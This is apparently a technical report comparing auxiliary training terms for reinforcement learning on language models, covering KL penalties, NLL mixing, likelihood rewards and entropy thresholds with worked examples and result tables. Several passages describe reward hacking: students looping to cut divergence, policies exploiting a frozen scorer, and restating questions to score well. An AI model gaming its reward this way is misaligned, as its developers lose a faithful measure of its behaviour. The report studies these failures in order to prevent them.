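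A student that can't match its teacher exactly can lower its total divergence by falling into a loop. Suppose it diverges by 0.05 nats per token in ordinary reasoning, which adds up to 400 nats over an 8,000-token answer. If it starts looping after 500 tokens, and the teacher also gives each repetition a high probability, the divergence inside the loop is close to zero. The total is then 25 nats from the first 500 tokens plus perhaps another 10 for entering the loop, so the useless answer has less than a tenth of the divergence of the full one.

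Scoring each token only on its own removes that incentive, but it doesn't stop the student from repeating itself once it has started. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) notes that the teacher's predictions tend to match the student's inside a repetition, so the teacher no longer provides guidance there. The reward can also be unreliable when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy experiment in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), it became an unstable training signal when the teacher spread its probability over many options.

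The direction of the divergence seems to matter. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares losses that range from KL(student ‖ teacher) to KL(teacher ‖ student). With the first, the student's entropy surged and then collapsed to nearly zero, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. With the second, which penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, entropy stayed stable and the student performed better.

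## The case for training on human-written text alongside the reward

Supporters of training on human-written text consider it the most reliable way to keep a policy close to real language. A policy trained to produce text that a frozen model rates highly will exploit that model's errors about how people write. It can't exploit a fixed set of documents in this way, because it neither writes nor chooses them.

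The combined objective adds the log-likelihood of documents $d$ from a collection $D$ to the reward, with a weight $\gamma$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d)\big]$$

The first part is the usual policy gradient. The second part raises the probability of every human-written text.

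Suppose the policy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the document contains the second one. The gradient of its log-likelihood is +0.9 for that token's logit and −0.7, −0.1 and −0.1 for the others. If the token's probability were only 0.001, the gradient for its logit would be 0.999, whereas a reward of 1 for the same token would give an average gradient of about 0.001, because the policy would have to sample the token first. Training on text can therefore bring back a word that the policy has almost stopped using. Over many documents, the gradients cancel once the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training on text doesn't favour the repetitive loops that score well under a frozen model.

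The weakness is that the loss acts only on the documents. If every context had its own free logits, as in Shen's proofs, training on documents would not change the answers to prompts. Any benefit depends on the network using the same weights for documents and answers. The objective does not penalise a policy that predicts web pages well but writes garbled answers to mathematics questions.

### The pretraining mix in InstructGPT

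Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the best-known use of this objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They trained GPT-3 with PPO on a reward model of human preferences, with a KL penalty towards a supervised version of the model. This training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD v2 and DROP. To recover the lost performance, they computed a second gradient on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied it by 27.8 and added it to the PPO gradient. They used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, or about 2 million over the run.

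Training on human-written text alongside the reward reduced the drops in performance on every benchmark. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but still scored lower on DROP, SQuAD v2 and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead cut the reward significantly and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores, even when Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 itself as the reference model. This may be because the KL penalty resists change on customers' prompts, where the developers wanted the model to change, while the text loss mostly preserves behaviour elsewhere.

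The result is weaker evidence about language drift, because the researchers did not test whether the mix kept the model's writing closer to ordinary English. Adding the mix did not greatly change which answers people preferred, and the larger models did slightly worse with it on prompts written for GPT-3.

### Preference losses that make good answers less likely

A similar term appears in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair has a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and the loss is

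$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As Lambert notes, training widens the gap between the two log-probabilities relative to the reference. It doesn't fix the level of either. If the chosen answer gains 5 nats and the rejected one loses 5, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.31. It falls by exactly as much if the chosen answer loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 15.

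The second outcome may seem odd, because the gradient contains an explicit push to raise the chosen answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the loss as that push and an equally weighted push to lower the rejected answer. But both pushes change the same weights. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step of size $\eta$,

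$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \approx \eta\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \approx \eta\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

The gap grows by $\eta\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, but the chosen answer still becomes less likely whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. This can happen when the two answers share much of their wording, as two attempts at the same word problem do, and the rejected answer has the larger gradient. For example, if $\|g_c\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 5$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 2$, the chosen answer loses 1 unit and the rejected one loses 3. That probability moves to texts outside the pair, and the loss does not constrain which ones.

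Adding the NLL of the chosen answer supplies the missing condition. In the example, if the NLL term has 1.25 times the weight of the DPO pushes, the change is +0.25 for the chosen answer and −0.5 for the rejected one. The term can also be too strong. With three times the weight, both answers become more likely, and the rejected one gains more.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested the combination on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat for each training problem, paired right solutions with wrong ones, and trained on the DPO loss plus the length-averaged NLL of the right solution. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

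| Training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| NLL on human solutions | 63.5 |
| NLL on the model's own right solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| NLL on right solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO and NLL together, one round | 73.1 |
| DPO and NLL together, four rounds | 81.6 |

The log-probability of the right solutions fell during training with plain DPO but rose when the NLL term was added. Training on NLL alone raised the log-probability of the wrong solutions almost as much as that of the right ones. Supervised training before DPO, instead of alongside it, did not help.

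These results support the NLL term more than they support human text, because the model wrote nearly all the correct solutions. Pang and colleagues added the human solution to each problem so that there would always be a correct one to choose, and supervised training on human solutions alone did slightly worse than training on the model's own. A falling log-probability is also not always a sign of trouble. In *AIPO* (2024), chosen and rejected answers both became less likely while the model's performance kept improving, and the NLL term served as a precaution against instability. A chat model has many good ways to answer a request, so it may lose less when one of them becomes rare.

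### Mixing demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Supervised training can also cause the forgetting that the InstructGPT mix was meant to prevent. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate with absolute directions and then had to use relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%. Lambert also reports later work by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its old ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the policy already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model, while a demonstration can be very different from anything the policy would write.

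This fits the InstructGPT result if one distinguishes pretraining data from new text. A pretrained model already predicts its pretraining data about as well as it can, so training on that data changes the model little until the policy drifts, whereas new demonstrations change it a lot from the first step. Developers who want to prevent forgetting therefore usually replay familiar data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning run on the open model Nemotron 3 Super that mixed in examples from the model's original post-training data and fresh answers sampled from the model itself. The sampled answers protect existing skills but contain no new human writing.

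Demonstrations have a different purpose, which is to teach what the policy would not discover by sampling. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) lists several recent methods that train on them during reinforcement learning. Most adjust the supervised weight as training proceeds: SRFT uses entropy to set it, for example, and SASR uses gradient sizes and the policy's divergence. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, restrict the supervised loss in three ways to protect what reinforcement learning has taught:

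- They use demonstrations only for difficult problems.
- They compute the loss only on tokens where the policy has high entropy.
- They freeze the parameters that matter most for reinforcement learning.

The second restriction probably works by avoiding conflicts. If the policy is 99% sure of one token and the demonstration contains another, the supervised gradient on the two logits is close to its maximum, and it overwrites a strong existing preference. Where the policy is unsure, the same loss only shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible under the policy. Yuan and colleagues report the best reasoning results of any such method at the time, using 1.5% of the demonstrations and 20.4% of the reinforcement-learning data that the previous best method used. So a small, well-chosen supervised loss can raise task scores. But a demonstration can come from a stronger model as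 easily as from a person, and better reasoning scores are not evidence of more natural language.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Most human text contains answers without the reasoning that led to them. One can still use such text by letting the policy write its own reasoning $z$ and then measuring how likely that reasoning makes the human answer $a^*$. With the log-probability as the reward, the gradient for a prompt $x$ is

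$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The method combines reinforcement learning on the reasoning with supervised training on the answer. It needs no automatic checker, so it also applies to proofs and essays.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. The table gives Llama's results on MATH problems with 32 samples per question. The first accuracy column uses greedy decoding, and the second uses sampling from all tokens. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer after the model's reasoning.

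| Reward or loss | Formula | Greedy, % | Sampled, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | $\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$ | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Binary | 1 for an exact match (scaled, with a little for format) | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | $\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$ | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Average probability | mean of the token probabilities of $a^*$ | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
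| Log-probability | $\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$ | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^*\rvert}\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$ | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.3 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the likelihood rewards slightly beat the binary one in greedy accuracy. It would be safer to call them about equal, because they ran only two seeds, and the binary reward beat log-probability in three of four settings when they used four samples per question instead of 32. The differences in perplexity are much larger. On Qwen with DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems, perplexity was 34.9 with the binary reward, 15.3 with the probability reward and 1.8 with the log-probability reward.

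The logarithm explains this difference. Raising the probability of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.69 nats to the log-probability reward, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Under the probability reward, the first change adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.5. A policy trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers its accuracy when it samples, which was 7 to 13 points below that of a policy trained on the binary reward across the four settings.

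Plain probability fails as a reward on long answers because it is too close to zero. Before training, Llama's average loss on reference proofs was 1.29 nats per token, which gives a 200-token proof a probability of about $10^{-112}$. Reasoning that cut the loss to 1.11 nats would make the proof several quadrillion times more likely. The probability reward would still be effectively zero, but the log-probability would rise by 36 nats. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so tiny differences in probability stay tiny. After training on proofs, perplexity was still 3.62 with the probability reward, compared with 3.04 with log-probability. This is why they describe log-probability as the only reward that performs well in every setup, although average probability came close on proofs, at 3.05.

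### The reasoning before the answer

On proofs, the log-probability reward matched the perplexity of supervised training without any reasoning, 3.04, by nearly eliminating the reasoning. Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting. On mathematics problems with short answers, it shrank at first and then recovered.

Part of the cause is visible before training. Among the starting model's attempts at the same problem, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely, so the reward favoured short reasoning from the first step. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty on short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less likely. They also tried starting with supervised training on answers placed after sampled reasoning, which kept the reasoning at roughly 100 to 200 tokens but did no better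 than supervised training alone. They point to an earlier experiment that ran about ten times as long, in which JEPO, a reward that averages the answer's probability over several samples before taking the logarithm, eventually beat supervised training on long answers.

Nothing ties the reasoning that survives training to human language either. The reward depends on the reasoning $z$ only through its effect on the likelihood of $a^*$, so a clear derivation and a string of private symbols receive the same reward if they make the answer equally likely. The human text constrains only what comes after the reasoning.

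### Self-aligned reward

A related reward does score the reasoning, but without a human answer to compare it with. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, measure how much the question $q$ lowers the perplexity of the policy's whole response $a$, and add the result to the reward for a right answer:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a) - \mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(a)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

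The current policy computes both perplexities. If a response has a perplexity of 4 on its own and 2 after the question, the second part is 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the reward at the usual weight of 0.2. The first use of a name or number from the question contributes the most. Repeating it contributes little, because the earlier text already makes it predictable. Padding dilutes the second part and so lowers the reward. Doubling the length of this example response with tokens that the question doesn't help predict would reduce the second part from 0.5 to 0.29.

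The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus this reward, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO accuracy, % | With self-aligned reward, % | GRPO length, tokens | With self-aligned reward, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.1 | 763 | 602 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.1 | 71.4 | 1,031 | 894 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.9 | 46.2 | 448 | 368 |
| Gemma3 1B | 31.8 | 32.2 | 1,866 | 1,017 |

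The added reward shortens answers more dependably than it improves accuracy. Han and colleagues claim that it raises accuracy by at least 4% over GRPO and shortens answers by at least 30%. Their figures show an average relative gain of 1.7% in accuracy and a 24% reduction in length. With PPO the averages are 4.2% and 38%, but accuracy fell on two of the four models. On LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, Phi-3.5-mini dropped from 67.6% under GRPO to 57.4% with the added reward.

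The reward also needs the check on correctness. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the perplexity difference alone, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 21.0% and the average response shrank to 84 tokens, perhaps because restating the question is an easy way to score well. Even with the check, the only human text is the question. Private shorthand could also score highly if the policy assigns it high probability after the question and low probability without it.

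## The case for thresholds instead of constant pressure

A constant penalty on NLL applies the same pressure to ordinary writing as to nonsense, so it can push NLL below the level of human-like text and lead the policy into the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues described. An entropy bonus has a similar problem because it keeps rewarding uncertainty even when the policy already explores enough. The argument for thresholds is that a term that is always active becomes a goal in its own right, so it should act only when entropy or NLL leaves its normal range.

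### Caps, floors and bands

Three penalties put this into practice, each with a weight $\lambda$:

$$P_{\text{cap}} = \lambda \max(0,\ \mathrm{NLL}(y) - \tau)$$

$$P_{\text{floor}} = \lambda \max(0,\ h_{\text{low}} - H)$$

$$P_{\text{band}} = \lambda\big[\max(0,\ h_{\text{low}} - H) + \max(0,\ H - h_{\text{high}})\big]$$

This report derives the cap on NLL from the argument above rather than from a published experiment. With $\tau = 3$, a text at 5 nats per token receives a penalty of $2\lambda$. Under GPT-2 Large, human web text (about 2.5 nats) and greedily decoded text (about 0.4) would both receive no penalty. The cap therefore discourages garbled text without rewarding loops, but discouraging loops would also require a minimum NLL. If a frozen model computes the NLL, the penalty belongs in the reward, not the loss.

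A floor on entropy limits the reward the policy must give up. In the earlier example with one rewarded token in a vocabulary of 100,000, a constant bonus of weight 0.1 left that token with 18% of the probability. With a floor of 0.1 nats, the token can have 99.4%, or 98.7% in a vocabulary of 10, so vocabulary size hardly matters. The weight also matters less, since any weight above about 0.06 gives the same optimum in the larger vocabulary because entropy above the floor adds no reward.

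GRPO can turn a tiny penalty into a large one. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right and one slightly exceeds the NLL cap. The penalty is the only difference between the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty was 0.01 or 1. Kwiatkowski and colleagues leave out the division, which avoids this.

The main objection to a cap is that, unlike a KL penalty, it does nothing to discourage drift below the cap. With a cap of 3 nats per token, a policy whose answers average 0.3 can drift to 3 without penalty. If strange wording raises the reward even slightly, training favors drifting all the way up to the cap.

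### Setting the cap from human text

Human writing gives a natural reference point for $\tau$. A developer could set it in three steps:

1. Collect human text of the same kind and length as the policy's answers.
2. Score it with the frozen model that will score the policy.
3. Set $\tau$ at a high percentile of the scores. At the 99th, only one human text in a hundred would incur the penalty.

The right threshold depends heavily on the kind of text. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, scored reference solutions with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The average perplexity was 4.83 (about 1.6 nats per token) on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and 2.45 (about 0.9 nats) on MATH. The model's own correct solutions had perplexities of only 1.16 (0.15 nats) on MBPP and 1.34 (0.29 nats) on MATH. A cap of 3 nats might suit web text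 under GPT-2, but it would be far too loose for mathematics under a newer model.

Averaging creates another loophole. Suppose an answer has 190 tokens at 0.5 nats and 10 nonsense tokens at 12 nats. The average is 1.08 nats, well under a cap of 3. An answer of the same length could contain up to 43 nonsense tokens and still pass. Padding also lowers the average. Adding 80 tokens at 0.5 nats to a 100-token text that averages 5 nats brings the average down to exactly 3.

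A cap of 8 nats on each token, for example, would catch the nonsense, but it would also penalise rare names and numbers. If 100,000 surnames were equally likely, the first mention of any one would have a surprisal of 11.5 nats. The cap could therefore train the policy to avoid names, exact figures and unusual words. A compromise is to cap the average over every run of 20 consecutive tokens. The table compares the three measures, in nats, on 200-token answers whose other tokens are all at 0.5.

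| Answer contains | Average over the answer | Highest single token | Highest 20-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nonsense tokens in a row | 1.08 | 12 | 6.25 |
| Ten nonsense tokens, evenly spaced | 1.08 | 12 | 1.08 |
| One rare surname | 0.56 | 11.5 | 1.05 |

A cap of 3 on the 20-token average catches the run of nonsense and does not penalise the surname, but it misses the scattered nonsense. Counting tokens above 8 nats would catch both kinds of nonsense but would also penalise a list of names.

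Related experiments give some reason to be wary of per-token limits. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on answers written by slightly older versions of the policy, and measured how far the probability of each sampled token had moved since then. Training was stable for 2,160 steps when they discarded whole answers whose average change exceeded a cutoff, but collapsed by step 1,237 when they applied the same cutoff to single tokens. In the collapsed run, accuracy on one competition benchmark fell from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3%, and entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6 nats.

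Their explanation is that a discarded token remains in the context of every later token, so training continues on text that the current policy might not have written. The criterion for discarding tokens measures drift between versions of the policy, not NLL under a frozen model. A penalty also differs from discarding because it still discourages the token.

### Target entropy and flooding

Researchers in robotics and simulated control set minimum levels of entropy well before anyone did so for language models. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose original version used a constant entropy weight. The right weight differed between tasks, and entropy changed unpredictably as the policy improved. The paper therefore made entropy a constraint, which *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment*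 (2023) writes as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big] \ge H_0 \ \text{ at every } t$$

The algorithm still uses an entropy bonus, but it adjusts the weight $\alpha$ during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the objective for the weight, whose derivative is simply the current entropy minus the target. Minimising it with step size $\eta$ gives

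$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \alpha - \eta\,(H - H_0)\big)$$

With a target of 0.3 nats, an entropy of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each update raises the weight by 0.002. If entropy stays above the target, the weight eventually falls to zero and the bonus disappears. Because the weight accumulates past errors, it responds slowly and can still be high after entropy has recovered, which pushes entropy past the target.

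Flooding applies a similar idea to supervised training. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping all keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, but *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* points out that they control the training loss only indirectly. A large network can still drive the loss almost to zero under mild regularisation. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) instead lets the developer choose a level $b$ below which the loss should not fall. The modified loss is

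$$\tilde L = |L - b| + b$$

Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above $b$, but below $b$ the gradient changes sign, so the optimiser raises the loss again. With $b = 0.1$, for example, a loss of 0.04 counts as 0.16 in the training objective. A floor on entropy works in much the same way, except that training to maximise reward, not the entropy term, is what pushes entropy below the floor.

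### EntroPIC

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, hold a language model's entropy at a target with proportional–integral control, the method behind many industrial controllers. They argue that a constant entropy weight suits language models poorly because pretrained models start with low entropy: a small weight fails to preserve exploration and a large one hurts performance. Their method has no entropy bonus and changes the weights on right and wrong answers instead:

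1. Measure the policy's average entropy $H^t$ on the current batch.
2. Compute a correction from the current error and the sum of past errors, with $K_p = 1$, $K_i = 0.01$ and a target of 0.1 nats:

$$\alpha^t = K_p\,(H^t - H_{\text{target}}) + K_i \sum_{k<t} (H^k - H_{\text{target}})$$

3. Find the tokens to which the policy gave a probability above 95%. Multiply their advantages by $1 + \alpha^t$ in better-than-average answers and by $1 - \alpha^t$ in worse-than-average ones. Leave all other tokens alone.

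Suppose entropy has been 0.05 nats for 100 steps. The current error contributes −0.05 and the past errors another −0.05, so $\alpha$ is −0.1. Likely tokens then get 90% of their usual reinforcement in good answers and 110% of their usual penalty in bad ones. Luo and colleagues' analysis implies that both changes raise entropy.

The sum of past errors is necessary when training keeps pulling entropy down. If balancing that pull takes a correction of −0.05, the current error alone supplies it only while entropy stays 0.05 nats below the target. The sum keeps growing until entropy reaches the target, and then it maintains the correction. Yang and colleagues prove that the current error is enough when all samples come from the current policy. This holds only if ordinary updates leave entropy unchanged in the long run, but entropy dropped considerably after 1,000 steps in their GRPO run on such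 samples.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base after some supervised training. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. AEC is an earlier method that keeps entropy above a target.

| Samples from | Method | Single attempt, % | Right at least once in several attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | GRPO | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| Current policy | AEC | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| Current policy | EntroPIC | 58.7 | 77.0 |
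| Older policy | GRPO | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| Older policy | EntroPIC, current error only | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| Older policy | EntroPIC, full version | 54.7 | 73.2 |

EntroPIC improved on GRPO both with samples from the current policy and with older ones, but the source of the samples mattered more. Switching plain GRPO from older samples to current ones raised its single-attempt accuracy by 5.9 points, while EntroPIC added 3.5 points with current samples and 5.4 with older ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may add little where current samples already keep entropy stable, and that developers have to choose the entropy target by hand.

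EntroPIC is also only partly a threshold method. It stops raising entropy at the target, but it also lowers entropy above the target, so there is no range in which entropy can vary freely. AEC lets entropy vary freely above the target. It did slightly worse than EntroPIC on average, though it scored higher on two of the six benchmarks.

### Entrocraft

Entrocraft uses a true two-sided band. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, control entropy by choosing which answers the policy learns from:

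1. Set a lower and an upper limit on the batch's average entropy.
2. Sample answers and compute their advantages as usual.
3. If entropy is inside the band, train on all the answers.
4. If it is below the band, drop every answer with a positive advantage. If it is above the band, drop every answer with a negative advantage.
5. Lower both limits gradually over the run.

When entropy is below the band, the policy learns only from its wrong answers, and there may be few of them. If seven of eight answers to a question are right, the update for that question depends on the one wrong answer. When Li and colleagues fixed the target at 0.5 nats, entropy fluctuated sharply and performance dropped after about 200,000 training samples. They attribute this to the scarcity of wrong answers. When they instead lowered the band from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 nats over the run, the policy was still improving after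 400,000 samples. A "normal range" for entropy therefore seems to depend on the stage of training.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Model | GRPO, single attempt | Entrocraft, single attempt | GRPO, pass@32 | Entrocraft, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 51.9 | 75.9 | 79.4 |
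| Qwen3 14B | 54.1 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 37.6 | 58.0 | 65.6 |

Entrocraft beat GRPO on every model, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues emphasise that their 4-billion-parameter model trained with Entrocraft outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one trained with GRPO. But it also outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Entrocraft, which suggests that the smaller model's run was unusually lucky or well tuned. They also claim a 50% improvement in pass@32 on AIME 2025, but in their results it rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, or two more problems out of 30.

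The longer runs are better evidence that entropy control prevents a plateau. Between 100,000 and 400,000 samples, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 9.9% to 9.4%, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. Clip-Cov, which has no entropy target, reached 15.0%, so most of the gain over GRPO did not require an entropy band. On MATH-500, however, Clip-Cov lost about two points in the last 100,000 samples after its entropy grew too high.

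Li and colleagues also ran EntroPIC on the 4-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 46.6%, slightly below plain GRPO. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results, but the two groups used different models and data, and neither had much reason to tune the other's method. The best level of entropy is also unsettled. EntroPIC's target was 0.1 nats and STARE's was 0.3, while Entrocraft started at 0.6. Both EntroPIC and Entrocraft rely on batch averages, which have the same weakness as average NLL. An average of 0.2 nats could mean 0.4 on half the questions and no exploration on the rest.

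### Thresholds for choosing training data

Developers can also use thresholds to decide what a model trains on. EMPO, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, rewards each answer according to the share of samples that agree with it. It measures entropy over the meanings of the answers instead of their tokens, and trains on a question only if

$$\delta_{\text{low}} < H < \delta_{\text{high}}$$

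If seven samples split four, two and one among three answers, the entropy is 0.96 nats. It would be 0 if they all agreed and 1.95 if they all differed. The upper limit on entropy removes questions on which the most common answer is unreliable. The lower limit removes questions on which more training would be redundant and could make the model overconfident.

Questions at either extreme already contribute nothing under GRPO, because all their answers get the same reward. The limits therefore matter for questions close to the extremes. For example, when answers split six to one, the entropy is 0.41 nats and the one different answer gets an advantage of −2.45, even though it may be correct. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with known answers. Those scores are for the whole method, so they don't show how much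 the limits contributed.

Wu and colleagues apply a threshold to single tokens in supervised fine-tuning. The model scores each reference solution once before training, and training then ignores every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning the model gave it a probability below 40%. This removes about 20% to 24% of the tokens. The table gives relative changes in performance, in percent, after fine-tuning on one task.

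| Model and training task | Ordinary, same task | Masked, same task | Ordinary, other tasks | Masked, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2 | +3.2 | −34.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8 | +6.4 | −14.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8 | 0.0 | −38.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8 | +7.8 | −36.7 | −2.9 |

Masking prevented nearly all the forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it made the models worse even at the task they were trained on. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to smaller weight changes, so a lower learning rate might achieve some of it. Masking also loses one of the main benefits of training on human text, because it blocks the gradient that would bring back words the policy has almost stopped using.

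FlashREINFORCE has an optional filter that ranks a failed answer's tokens by entropy and penalises only the top share $q$. Hu and colleagues reasoned that a failed answer can contain many good steps, and that penalising them all is wasteful. In failed attempts at computer-terminal tasks, 72% of the places that annotators marked as causing the failure were among the most uncertain fifth of tokens. Because the filter uses ranks instead of a fixed cutoff, it removes the same share of tokens however certain the policy is.

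A light filter helped slightly, but a strong one hurt performance. On mathematics, penalising the top 90% of tokens raised the average score from 36.9% to 37.9% after 2,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by step 4,000. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use a Python tool, the same filter raised its best score from 37.0% to 39.4%. Penalising only the top 20% lowered the best score to 32.2%, and the model almost stopped calling the tool. A strong filter leaves most high-probability tokens unpenalised, which may remove much of the pressure that keeps entropy up.

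## What the terms do when the reward is unreliable

Most of the methods so far used a reward that was nearly always right, or no outside reward at all. In practice, the checkers that assign rewards make mistakes. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a weak set of tests may pass a broken program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

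Auxiliary terms have different effects depending on how the reward is unreliable. A random reward is unrelated to the answer. A wrong label rewards one particular wrong answer every time. An exploitable reward, often from a learned judge, is given for some pattern that the policy can learn to produce whatever the question.

### Random rewards

Suppose a coin flip decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0. The coin is independent of the answer, so the average policy gradient splits into a product:

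$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0$$

Both factors are zero. The baseline makes the advantage average zero, and the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the policy's own samples. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes no difference, since it also depends only on the coins. If the objective includes an auxiliary term $f$ with weight $\lambda$, that term is all that remains on average:

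$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J] = \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)]$$

When the reward is random, a term's weight affects only the speed of training, so even a tiny weight eventually leads the policy to the term's own optimum. With a good reward, a small weight causes only a small distortion. The table shows where each term leads a policy that starts at (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) when the fixed model or reference is (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1).

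| Auxiliary term | Where it leads | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Uniform noise | 25% for each token |
| Entropy minimisation | One output, usually the current favourite | Always the first token |
| Likelihood under a fixed model | That model's most probable text | Always the second token |
| KL penalty | The reference model | 70% for the second token, 10% for each of the others |
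| Entropy floor of 0.1 nats | Nowhere, unless entropy falls below the floor | No change |

A KL penalty is the safest of the constant terms here, because the worst it can do is undo the training.

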